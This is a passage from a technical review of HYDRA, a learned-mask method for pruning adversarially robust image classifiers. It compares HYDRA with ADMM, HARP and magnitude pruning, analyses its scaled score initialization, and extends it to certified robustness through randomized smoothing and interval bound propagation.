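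ADMM-based pruning still ranks weights by size, but the robust loss has influenced those sizes. HYDRA uses the same kind of loss but searches for the mask differently. Comparing HYDRA with ADMM-based pruning therefore shows the effect of the search more clearly than comparing it with plain magnitude pruning does.

Sehwag and colleagues ran HYDRA on the dense VGG16 from earlier ADMM work, with the same adversarial training. The dense network had a robust accuracy of 44.2%. ADMM reached 44.4% and HYDRA 45.1% at 90% sparsity, and ADMM reached 43.6% and HYDRA 44.7% at 95%. At 99%, the gap widened to 3.8 points, with ADMM at 34.1% and HYDRA at 37.9%. Magnitude pruning also scored 34.1% in the first table, but it started from a much more robust dense network, so the two results are not comparable.

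HYDRA also outperformed ADMM on six other architectures at 99% sparsity. On five of them, it led by 2.9 to 6.3 points in robust accuracy. On the sixth, the compact MobileNet-v2, HYDRA reached 26.4%, while ADMM failed to train and scored 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. ADMM also took longer, using 100 epochs for pruning and 300 in total, compared with 20 and 220 for HYDRA.

Zhao and Wressnegger later compared HYDRA with ADMM under AutoAttack, starting both from the same dense networks. With PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, ResNet-18 scored 37.64% with ADMM and 40.89% with HYDRA, and VGG16 scored 32.21% with ADMM and 36.15% with HYDRA. HYDRA's lead was larger, between 4.7 and 7.0 points, with two other forms of adversarial training. On ImageNet at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 3.7% with ADMM and 10.1% with HYDRA. They were promoting their own competing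 method, HARP, so they had little reason to favor HYDRA over ADMM.

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues is less favorable to HYDRA. On VGG16, HYDRA led ADMM by about four points at every sparsity. On ResNet-18, the two were within half a point of each other at 90% and 95% sparsity, and HYDRA led by 1.6 points at 99%. But HYDRA's dense ResNet-18 was more robust before pruning, at 46.9% compared with 44.4% for ADMM's. ADMM therefore lost slightly less when pruned to 99%, 7.2 points compared with 8.1 for HYDRA. The results in which both methods pruned the same dense network deserve more weight, but HYDRA's advantage over ADMM depends on the network and the training.

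### Which weights the learned mask keeps

Histograms by Sehwag and colleagues showed that HYDRA keeps many fairly small weights, though not those closest to zero. HYDRA and magnitude pruning keep the same number of weights in each layer, so each weight that HYDRA keeps but magnitude pruning removes takes the place of a larger one.

HYDRA's choice of which weights to keep matters even before fine-tuning. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA's network had 35.8% robust accuracy immediately after the mask search, with its remaining weights still at their original values. The magnitude-pruned network reached only 34.1% after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised HYDRA's accuracy to 41.7%, so in this case at least, the mask chosen with frozen weights was still better after the weights changed. With WRN-28-4 on SVHN, however, fine-tuning slightly lowered HYDRA's results, and Sehwag and colleagues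 thought a mismatch in learning rates might be the cause.

The histograms count weights by size but don't show the inputs those weights multiply or the other weights they combine with, so they can't explain why a particular small weight is useful. They are consistent with a search that keeps the weights most useful under attack, but also with one that improves accuracy in general, not specifically under attack.

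Attempts to link robustness to weight size alone have given conflicting results. Zhao and Wressnegger compared the weights in pruned VGG16 networks and found that HYDRA's were farther from zero than ADMM's, which they connected with HYDRA's higher robustness. But HARP's weights were mostly smaller than HYDRA's, and HARP was even more robust. HARP also distributes its weights differently across layers, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

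In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras and colleagues measured how far each test image lay from the dense network's decision boundary, using an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. For HYDRA's VGG16 at 95% sparsity, pruning caused 4.9% of clean images to go from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. There was a 94% probability that a random image from the first group lay closer to the boundary than a random image that stayed correct.

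Pruning thus seems to shift the decision boundary slightly, so that images close to it end up on the wrong side. This would also help explain why pruning reduces robustness more than clean accuracy, since an image that is still classified correctly after the shift may now be close enough to the boundary for an attack to push it across.

ADMM changed more of VGG16's predictions than HYDRA did. At 95% sparsity, 6.0% of clean images went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. HYDRA may stay closer to the dense network because it freezes the weights while searching for the mask, though the two methods started from different dense networks in this study.

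### Whether the robust loss is responsible

Unlike magnitude pruning, HYDRA learns the mask by training, and it trains on attacked images. Sehwag and colleagues emphasized the attacked images, but one of their experiments suggests that learning the mask accounts for part of the gain.

In that experiment they trained the dense network, the scores and the pruned network on clean images and measured clean accuracy. HYDRA still did better than magnitude pruning in all eight comparisons. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 90.4%, with a reported margin of error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Since training used no attacks, this 4.3-point gain cannot come from a robust loss.

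HYDRA's gains are larger in points under attack, but magnitude pruning also does more damage under attack. The earlier formula gives the share of the damage that HYDRA avoided in both sets of results at 99% sparsity.

| Network and dataset | Without attacks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 43% |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 53% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 70% | 73% |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 52% | 48% |

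In three of the four cases, HYDRA avoids about the same share of the damage with and without attacks. The share is clearly larger under attack only for WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10. If magnitude pruning were especially unsuited to robust networks, the share should be larger under attack in most cases.

The table doesn't prove that learned masks help regardless of which loss trains the scores. In both columns, the training loss matches the accuracy being tested, either clean or under attack. The results are consistent with learned masks helping only when the two match, but also with a mask trained on clean images working just as well for a robust network.

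The clean results also depend on every layer keeping the same share of weights. Zhao and Wressnegger found that magnitude pruning with a share that varied by layer beat HYDRA for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity.

### The reviewers' objection

In 2020, after reading a reply from Sehwag and colleagues, a reviewer of their HYDRA paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, still urged them to separate the effect of the pruning algorithm from the effect of the loss. The reviewer thought it might be unfair to compare HYDRA, which prunes with an adversarial loss, with algorithms that prune with an ordinary one, and suggested rerunning those algorithms with the adversarial loss. Another reviewer wanted ADMM as the main baseline because it already combines pruning with robust training. The chair who summarized the reviews also wanted the strongest possible baseline throughout.

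The comparison with ADMM partly answers this objection, since ADMM also trains on attacked images before it prunes. HYDRA's lead over ADMM suggests that its search is better, or at least better suited to very high sparsity. The comparison does not show how well HYDRA's search would work with an ordinary loss.

The first reviewer had also suspected that robust accuracy simply follows clean accuracy, so that any good pruning method would preserve both. The published figures partly support this. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, 54% of the images that VGG16 classified correctly when clean stayed correct under attack with magnitude pruning, compared with 57% with HYDRA. If the share had been 54% for both methods, HYDRA's higher clean accuracy would still have produced 5.4 of the 7.6 points it gained in robust accuracy over magnitude pruning.

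For WRN-28-4, replacing magnitude pruning with HYDRA raised the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack from 54% to 63%. Better clean accuracy explains only 4.9 points of the 11.2-point gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN at the same sparsity, this network gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy while its clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. For VGG16 on SVHN, the share that stayed correct fell slightly, and the whole gain in robust accuracy came from better clean accuracy.

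Sehwag and colleagues argued for the robust loss on more general grounds. Magnitude pruning was designed for ordinary networks and works well on them, but it greatly reduces the performance of adversarially trained ones. They thought it better to search directly for the mask that least harms the property one wants to keep. The same search worked with several kinds of robust training.

One HYDRA experiment shows that the loss affects what a mask preserves. It used different losses to choose which half of an adversarially trained VGG16's weights to keep, with no fine-tuning afterward. A mask trained on clean images gave 94.1% clean accuracy, far above the dense network's 82.7%. A mask trained on attacked images kept 51.4% robust accuracy, almost as much as the dense network. The large rise in clean accuracy suggests that the first mask lost some robustness, but the paper reports only its clean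 accuracy. Keeping half of the weights also allows many more possible masks than keeping 1% of them.

A robust loss alone does not ensure that a learned mask beats magnitude pruning. When Sehwag and colleagues started the search from random scores, the search did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity, even though it used the same attacked images.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start from one adversarially trained network and make three masks at the same sparsity, one from weight magnitudes, one from scores trained on clean images, and one from scores trained on attacked images. All three pruned networks would then go through the same adversarial fine-tuning and AutoAttack evaluation. The gap between the magnitude mask and the clean-image mask would measure the benefit of learning the mask, and the gap between the two learned masks would measure the benefit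 of the robust loss.

The answer would also affect how much computation the search needs. Without the ten-step PGD attack, each update of the scores would need about one-eleventh as many gradient computations. If fine-tuning could restore the robustness that such a search does not optimize for, the search would not need the attack.

No published study appears to have trained HYDRA-style scores on an ordinary loss and then fine-tuned the pruned network adversarially, and the closest experiments differ in important ways.

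Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested almost the reverse combination. They learned masks for the language model BERT on an adversarial loss, then fine-tuned the remaining weights normally. The test attacks replaced words or characters. On movie reviews, with 20% of the weights deleted, accuracy under one such attack was 55.2%, compared with 7.8% for the full model, 3.6% for a mask from an earlier method that ignores attacks, and 6.8% for a random mask. A mask can therefore keep much of its robustness after ordinary fine-tuning. But the sparsity was low, and Zheng and colleagues reported whichever sparsity between 10% and 90% gave the most robust result.

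Another study of text classifiers, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022), tested the effect of removing the adversarial loss. Accuracy under attack on movie reviews fell from 63.8% to 6.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed. This effect is much larger than any in the HYDRA comparison, but the rest of the training in this study added very little robustness, since randomly pruned networks scored 6.2%. HYDRA's networks go through adversarial training both before and after the search, so searching on clean images might reduce their robustness far less.

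An ordinary loss can also destroy robustness that a network already has. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes pruning a robust image classifier to a quarter of its size without using any attacked images. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero with an ordinary classification loss, but was 25.5% with a loss that made the pruned network imitate the robust original. This method uses the loss both to choose which weights to delete and to change the weights, and no adversarial fine-tuning follows. The result is a reason to be wary of ordinary training after pruning, but it isn't evidence of how a mask learned on clean images would perform if the weights stayed frozen during the search and adversarial training came afterward.

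## How the starting scores decide the result

Sehwag and colleagues credit HYDRA's success mainly to the values that the importance scores have before the search begins. For a weight $\theta_j$ in layer $i$, the starting score is

$$s_j^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}}\cdot\frac{\theta_j}{\max|\theta_i|},$$

where $\max|\theta_i|$ is the largest absolute weight in the layer and the fan-in is the number of inputs to one unit. They call this scaled initialization.

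In a convolutional layer, the fan-in is the area of a filter times the number of input channels. Filters of 3 by 3 on 64 channels have a fan-in of 576, and the square root of 6/576 is about 0.102. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.4 in absolute value, dividing by 0.4 puts every weight between −1 and 1, and multiplying by the square root narrows that range to between −0.102 and 0.102. A weight of 0.4 then starts with a score of 0.102, a weight of −0.25 with −0.064, and a weight of 0.1 with 0.026.

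Within a layer, the formula multiplies every weight by the same positive constant $c$, so $|s_j^{(0)}| = c\,|\theta_j|$ and the search starts exactly at the magnitude-pruned mask. The constant differs between layers, but this does not affect the first mask because HYDRA ranks each layer separately. The HYDRA software produces its magnitude-pruning baseline by setting the scores with the formula and never updating them.

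The square root comes from a standard rule for setting random weights before training. The rule draws each weight uniformly between $-\sqrt{6/\text{fan-in}}$ and $\sqrt{6/\text{fan-in}}$, which keeps signals at a stable size as they pass through the layers. That reasoning doesn't apply to scores, because the network only ranks them and never multiplies a signal by them. The support for scaled initialization therefore comes from experiments.

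### Random starting scores

In the main experiment, Sehwag and colleagues ran HYDRA on VGG16 and CIFAR-10 with random starting scores drawn from four common distributions. They kept the trained weights, the robust loss and the fine-tuning the same. The table gives robust accuracy against PGD after fine-tuning, with the range over the four distributions.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
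|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, scaled starting scores | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| HYDRA, random starting scores | 44.8–45.2 | 42.1–42.5 | 36.4–36.8 |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

At 90% and 95% sparsity, 20 epochs of search from random scores produced a worse mask than magnitude pruning, which needs no extra computation. At 99%, the search beat magnitude pruning by 2.3 to 2.7 points but was still about five points below scaled initialization. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern.

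In robust accuracy, random starts are less than a point behind training from scratch at 90% sparsity, about equal to it at 95%, and about 12 points ahead at 99%. Sehwag and colleagues write that random starts perform even worse than training from scratch, but of these three sparsities, that is true only at 90%. At 99%, the search benefits a lot from the trained weights even when it starts badly.

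The four distributions never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters. Standard Kaiming-uniform, one of the four, gives scores exactly the same range as scaled initialization, but it reached 36.4% at 99% sparsity, compared with 41.7% for scaled initialization. The random scores are larger on average than the scaled ones, because most trained weights are much smaller than the largest one in their layer. Even so, the comparison suggests that most of the gap comes from which weights start with high scores.

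### Why a random start does badly

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why gradient descent should converge more slowly, and to a worse mask, from random scores. In response, Sehwag and colleagues compared scaled initialization with six alternatives, including the four above, at 99% sparsity. They recorded robust accuracy and gradient size during the search. With scaled initialization, accuracy rose faster and ended higher, and the gradients were much larger throughout. The researchers concluded that the larger gradients cause the better result.

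They did not explain why the gradients differ, but a likely reason is that a random mask removes most of what the network learned in training. In a layer with a fan-in of 576, each unit keeps about six incoming weights at 99% sparsity. If those six are chosen by random scores, they preserve very little of what the unit computed before.

A simple model shows how much is lost. Assume that a unit's inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The correlation between its weighted sum before and after pruning is then

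$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \theta_j^2}{\sum_{j} \theta_j^2}}.$$

A random mask at 99% sparsity keeps about 1% of the total squared weight, so $\rho$ is about 0.10. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest 1% hold about 8.5% of the total, so magnitude pruning gives a $\rho$ of about 0.29. At 90% sparsity, $\rho$ is 0.32 for a random mask and 0.66 for magnitude pruning. These correlations are for a single layer, and the error compounds over the depth of VGG16. The numbers are only a rough guide because real inputs are correlated and real weights don't follow a perfect bell curve.

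A random mask also affects the gradients, because the error signal behind each score's gradient travels backward through the surviving weights, and fewer of those are large. Many networks of this kind rescale each unit's output to a standard size, which can offset the shrinkage but can't restore the lost pattern. Once a network can no longer classify its inputs, its gradients are also a poor guide to which weights would help a working network.

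A second likely problem is that random initialization gives some near-zero weights high scores. Updates to these scores are tiny, so such a weight leaves the mask only when the scores of other weights rise above its own. A large, useful weight may also start near the bottom of the ranking and need many updates to reach the top 1%. Scaled initialization avoids both delays.

Random starting scores can work, as they do in edge-popup, but edge-popup keeps 30% to 70% of the weights, so its first mask removes far less. Sehwag and colleagues gave the random and scaled starts 20 epochs each, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether a longer search would close the gap.

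### Scale and learning rate

The size of the starting scores matters separately from their order. Multiplying every score in a layer by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change their ranking, so the mask stays the same. The straight-through gradient doesn't change either, because it depends on the scores only through the mask and their signs. But each update now moves the scores by a smaller fraction of their size if $c > 1$, or a larger fraction if $c < 1$.

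To make this exact, write $h(s)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Because $h(cs) = h(s)$, the substitution $s = c\,r$ turns the update $s \leftarrow s - \eta\,h(s)$ into

$$r \leftarrow r - \frac{\eta}{c}\,h(r).$$

A search that starts from $c\,r$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore produces the same sequence of masks as a search that starts from $r$ with learning rate $\eta/c$, given the same batches and attacks. Making the starting scores ten times larger has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ten. This also holds with momentum and with a learning rate that declines on a fixed schedule. It fails with weight decay, which shrinks each score in proportion to its size, unless the decay is also rescaled.

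*Latent Weights Do Not Exist* (Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) proves a closely related theorem for binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or +1. Training such a network usually involves a hidden real number for each weight, whose sign sets the weight. The paper shows that multiplying the learning rate and the hidden numbers' starting values by the same factor doesn't change the binary weights, provided that the gradient estimate doesn't depend on the size of the hidden numbers.

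In one of their experiments, a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01, but multiplying the starting values by 0.01 gave the lower rate the same improvement. Helwegen and colleagues interpret the size of a hidden number as inertia, because a larger number needs a stronger or longer push before its sign flips. *Understanding weight-magnitude hyperparameters in training binary networks* (2023) likewise argues that settings that act through this size, including the starting values and the learning rate, need to be reinterpreted.

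In HYDRA, the inertia of a weight is the distance between its score and the cutoff for staying in the network. Helwegen and colleagues could rescale each weight in a binary network separately, because each has its own threshold at zero. But HYDRA compares the scores within a layer, so they must all be rescaled by the same constant to preserve their ranking.

The square root in scaled initialization thus acts as a learning rate for each layer. For layers with 3 by 3 filters, the table compares scaled initialization with scores that range from −1 to 1.

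| Input channels | Fan-in | Largest starting score | Equivalent increase in learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.47 | 2.1 times |
| 64 | 576 | 0.10 | 9.8 times |
| 256 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 19.6 times |
| 512 | 4,608 | 0.04 | 27.7 times |

No single learning rate would reproduce this pattern, because layers with more inputs get a larger increase. Dividing by the largest weight has a similar side effect, because one unusually large weight makes all the other scores in its layer start smaller and move faster relative to their size.

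### The scaling experiment

Sehwag and colleagues tested the scale by replacing the 6 in the formula with other numbers. They pruned VGG16 to 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy after the search, without fine-tuning.

| Number under the root | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 35.7 |
| 6 | 66.8 | 35.8 |
| 8 | 66.7 | 34.7 |
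| 10 | 66.4 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 65.0 | 33.2 |
| 14 | 66.1 | 35.2 |

"None" presumably means that the scores run from −1 to 1. With this setting, robust accuracy was 4.2 points lower and clean accuracy 8.9 points lower than with the chosen value. This fits the derivation. Without the square root, the scores are up to 28 times larger in the widest layers, so the same updates change the ranking much more slowly.

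The experiment is weaker evidence for the choice of 6. Its robust accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than with 4 and 10. The results also fall to 33.2 at 12 and rise again to 35.2 at 14, which looks like random variation of a point or two. The paper gives no margins of error. Going from 2 to 14 changes the scale by a factor of only 2.6, which is equivalent to lowering a learning rate from 0.17 to 0.07. The data support a scaling factor of roughly this size but can't identify the best value.

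The derivation also casts doubt on the idea that weak gradients alone explain why random starts fail. If the gradients were just too small, a higher learning rate or smaller random scores would fix the problem. Sehwag and colleagues varied the scale only for scores that start in proportion to the weights, so they did not test smaller random scores.

A low learning rate can also unintentionally keep a search close to its starting point. HYDRA normally trains the scores with an initial learning rate of 0.1, but Sehwag and colleagues found this too high for some networks, especially with two kinds of certified training, and used 0.001 instead. Apart from any weight decay, this has the same effect as making the starting scores 100 times larger. The masks in those experiments should therefore have stayed closer to magnitude pruning, unless the gradients were also much larger.

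### How much training the search needs

Sehwag and colleagues tested how many images and epochs it takes to improve on the magnitude-pruned mask. They varied each in a separate experiment with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy after fine-tuning.

In the data experiment, at 99% sparsity, the searches used from ten images to the whole training set, and the gains became substantial only from about 5,000 images. A small sample probably gives the scores a misleading signal, since a weight that helps on ten images may be useless on others. Another possible explanation is that smaller samples gave the scores fewer updates in which to move away from their starting values, whatever the quality of the signal. If every search made 20 passes over its images, which the paper doesn't specify, a search with 5,000 images made only a tenth as many updates as one with all 50,000.

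Five passes were enough for large gains in the epoch experiment. Each search lowered its learning rate gradually over its own length, so the short searches were complete runs rather than early stages of the long one. Five passes over 50,000 images involve as many updates as 20 passes over 12,500, so the number of updates could explain the results of both experiments. Training on 5,000 images for ten times as many epochs would separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the number of images.

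The gains come quickly partly because the search starts with a mask that already works to some extent and only has to swap some of the weights in it. The swaps with the largest estimated benefit tend to come first, and later ones add less.

### A learned mask or a corrected magnitude mask

Reviewers of the paper by Sehwag and colleagues considered the starting scores its main novelty and asked why they worked. One wrote that the paper gave no theoretical or intuitive explanation. Another said the method biased importance toward larger weights. The main response was the gradient measurements, which describe what happens during the search but don't explain it. Later methods have kept the approach anyway. Zhao and Wressnegger use the same formula in HARP, including the constant 6, and call the initialization crucial. In 2025, Piras and colleagues also started the scores in *S2AP* in proportion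 to the weights.

The reviewer's remark about bias can be made precise. Putting the scaled start into the earlier formula for a score's final size, under the same assumptions, gives

$$a_j^{(T)} = |\theta_j|\,\big(c + \eta\,b_j\big), \qquad b_j = -\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta_j)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_j^{(t)},$$

where $g_j^{(t)}$ is the same gradient as before. The quantity $b_j$ is positive if, over the whole search, the gradients favored a larger absolute value for the weight. HYDRA's final ranking is therefore the magnitude ranking with a learned correction for each weight. If $c$ is very large, the correction hardly matters and the result is magnitude pruning. If $c$ is close to zero, the ranking depends almost entirely on the estimated benefit $|\theta_j|\,b_j$. The scaling factor sets the balance between the two.

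In the layer whose largest weight is 0.4, $c$ is about 0.26. If a weight of 0.25 has zero correction, a weight of 0.1 overtakes it when $\eta\,b_j$ exceeds $1.5c$, or about 0.38. Without the square root, $c$ would be 2.5 and $\eta\,b_j$ would have to exceed 3.75.

A random start removes the size of the weight from the starting score but not from the updates:

$$a_j^{(T)} = |r_j| + \eta\,|\theta_j|\,b_j,$$

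where $r_j$ is the random score. Weight size thus influences the mask even in a search that starts at random, and the experiment with random starts doesn't compare a search that uses magnitudes with one that ignores them.

That experiment still helps separate the effect of the starting scores from that of the search. At 90% and 95% sparsity, a search from a random start does worse than magnitude pruning alone. HYDRA's lead at those levels therefore depends on improving a mask that is already good, and "corrected magnitude mask" is a fair description. At 99%, the search beats magnitude pruning even from a random start, so the attacked loss provides useful information that the magnitude ranking lacks. The search does better still when it starts from that ranking.

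A more direct measure would be the share of weights kept by HYDRA's mask that magnitude pruning also keeps at each sparsity. The published histograms don't show this. Even a large overlap would be inconclusive, because swapping a few important weights could account for most of the improvement.

Zhao and Wressnegger provide further evidence with two reduced versions of HARP, both starting from scaled scores. The first leaves the scores at their starting values, which rank weights by size. It learns only the layer budgets, the share of weights each layer may keep. The second learns the scores but gives every layer the same share, as HYDRA does. The table shows robust accuracy against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 for networks adversarially trained with PGD.

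| Network | Sparsity | Ranking by size, learned budgets | Learned scores, equal budgets | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99% | 46.7 | 39.8 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 46.6 | 43.7 | 50.4 |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 28.0 | 34.0 | 37.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 27.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |

At 99% sparsity, once each layer has a suitable budget, learning the scores instead of ranking weights by size adds only 2.0 points for VGG16 and 3.7 for ResNet-18. Much of the damage from magnitude pruning at this sparsity therefore seems to come from forcing every layer to keep the same share of its weights, rather than from a poor ranking within layers. At 99.9%, where one weight in a thousand remains, learning the scores adds 9.3 and 11.9 points, so ranking by size is no longer a good substitute for learning the scores.

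## Learned masks for certified robustness

A network that withstands PGD or AutoAttack may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only the test images that a network is guaranteed to classify correctly under every change within a stated limit. HYDRA can train masks for certified accuracy if a loss tied to such a guarantee replaces the loss on attacked images. The frozen weights, starting scores and update rule stay the same. Sehwag and colleagues tried three kinds of certified training: randomized smoothing, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain. For each, they used the same loss to train the dense network, learn the scores and fine-tune.

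### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing classifier $f$ by taking a vote over noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, defined the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

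The noise $\varepsilon$ shifts each color value by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ outputs most often under this noise.

A large majority in this vote gives a guarantee, because a small change to the image can shift only some of the votes. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class. The answer then stays the same under any change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is below the certified radius

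$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius is zero when $p_A$ is 0.5, equals $\sigma$ at about 0.84, and reaches $2\sigma$ at about 0.98.

The proof considers every classifier that gives the top class with probability $p_A$ around $x$, and finds the one that a change $\delta$ hurts most. This worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Moving the image by $\delta$ lowers the probability of the top class to

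$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. Such a classifier could exist, so $p_A$ alone cannot justify a larger radius. With more than two classes, a tighter bound on the runner-up's probability can enlarge the radius. *Position* (2025), which criticizes the idea that certificates make a system secure, still describes this way of deriving the radius as the best-performing one.

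No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the test estimates it by sampling. Sehwag and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely top class and another 10,000 to bound its probability with 99.9% confidence. They set the noise level to 0.25 and the radius to 110/255, or about 0.431. An image therefore needed a $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ of at least 0.431/0.25, or about 1.73, which corresponds to a $p_A$ of at least about 0.958. To allow for sampling error, $f$ had to classify roughly 9,640 of the 10,000 copies correctly.

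This sampling offsets some of the computation saved by pruning. Deleting 99% of the weights reduces the work in each pass through the network, but certifying one image takes about 10,000 passes.

### From a radius to a per-pixel limit

The certified radius limits the total length of a change, whereas the attacks in earlier experiments had a separate limit for each color value. Moving all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 gives a change of length

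$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{2}{255}\approx\frac{110.9}{255}\approx 0.435.$$

No change limited to 2/255 per value is longer than 0.435, so certified accuracy at that radius is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used this conversion. The HYDRA experiments rounded the radius down to 110/255, which strictly covers a per-pixel limit of only 1.98/255. The difference hardly matters, since covering the full limit would raise the required probability only from 0.958 to 0.959.

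The guarantee also covers changes that the per-pixel limit rules out. An attacker could change one color value by almost 110 levels, or 100 values by almost 11 levels each, and the model's answer would stay the same. An image can fail the certificate and still be robust at 2/255, because the certificate also requires protection against these larger changes.

### Training scores on noise

For smoothing, HYDRA trains its scores on the noise-stability loss of Carmon and colleagues:

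$$L_{\text{stab}}=-\log p(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2I)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

Here $p$ denotes the masked network's predicted class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean image and a noisy copy, and $\beta$ sets its importance. A weight's score rises when keeping it helps the network classify the image correctly and give a similar answer under noise.

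Computing this loss requires no attack, so each update avoids the ten gradient steps of PGD. The loss trains the network to give the correct class a wide margin in the vote. It is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the guarantee comes only from the sampling test afterward. The noise is far larger than the attack's perturbation, with a standard deviation of about 64 levels per color value.

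The table gives certified accuracy at radius 110/255 for the dense network, then for magnitude pruning and HYDRA, in that order, at each sparsity.

| Network and dataset | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 59.6 / 60.7 | 56.8 / 59.9 | 44.1 / 54.4 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 61.0 / 63.0 | 59.9 / 62.5 | 49.1 / 56.0 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 60.1 | 59.9 / 59.9 | 59.8 / 59.3 | 51.9 / 58.6 |
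| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 62.2 | 62.2 / 62.3 | 61.4 / 62.0 | 45.0 / 59.6 |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's certified accuracy is 6.7 to 14.6 points higher than magnitude pruning's. On SVHN at 90% and 95%, magnitude pruning loses so little accuracy that a better mask can barely improve on it, and HYDRA does slightly worse in one case. Differences this small are probably noise, because certified accuracy varied by about a point between runs when Carmon and colleagues trained a wider network three times with a similar loss.

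At 99% sparsity, HYDRA avoids a larger share of the drop in certified robustness from magnitude pruning than it did of the drop with PGD training in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-10, it avoids 61% of the drop for VGG16, compared with 43% with PGD training, but only 49% for WRN-28-4, compared with 53%. On SVHN, it avoids 82% for VGG16 and 85% for WRN-28-4, compared with 73% and 48%. Random noise can therefore guide the search for masks about as well as PGD.

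The clean accuracies in this experiment are unreliable. For magnitude pruning, the paper lists the same clean accuracy for VGG16 and WRN-28-4 at every sparsity on both datasets, such as 65.1% at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Two different networks are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point in all six cases, so one network's figures are probably a copying error. The certified accuracies do differ between the networks.

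### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without sampling. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with centers $\mu$ and radii $r$, the weighted sums have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $|W|$ their absolute values and $b$ the constants that the layer adds. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, which can't widen a range.

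At the output, the ranges give a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and every other class. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed change to the input can change the predicted class. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that using these lower bounds in place of the actual margins in the cross-entropy loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training can then reduce this upper bound directly.

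If a unit has weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, and each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the output radius is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.17. Deleting the two weights with the smallest magnitudes, 0.3 and −0.1, reduces it to 0.13.

A narrower range isn't always a better one, because deleting weights also moves the center. Suppose that all four inputs are centered on 0.5.

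| Weights kept | Center | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| 0.8 and −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.44 to 0.66 |

If the correct answer depends on a high output from this unit, magnitude pruning lowers the guaranteed value (the lower end of the range) from 0.08 to 0.02, even though the range shrinks. Keeping the weights 0.8 and 0.3 instead raises it to 0.44. Each weight contributes $\theta_j\mu_j-|\theta_j|r_j$ to this value, the same form as a weight's contribution to a linear classifier's margin under attack. An interval loss can therefore guide the scores toward keeping this pair.

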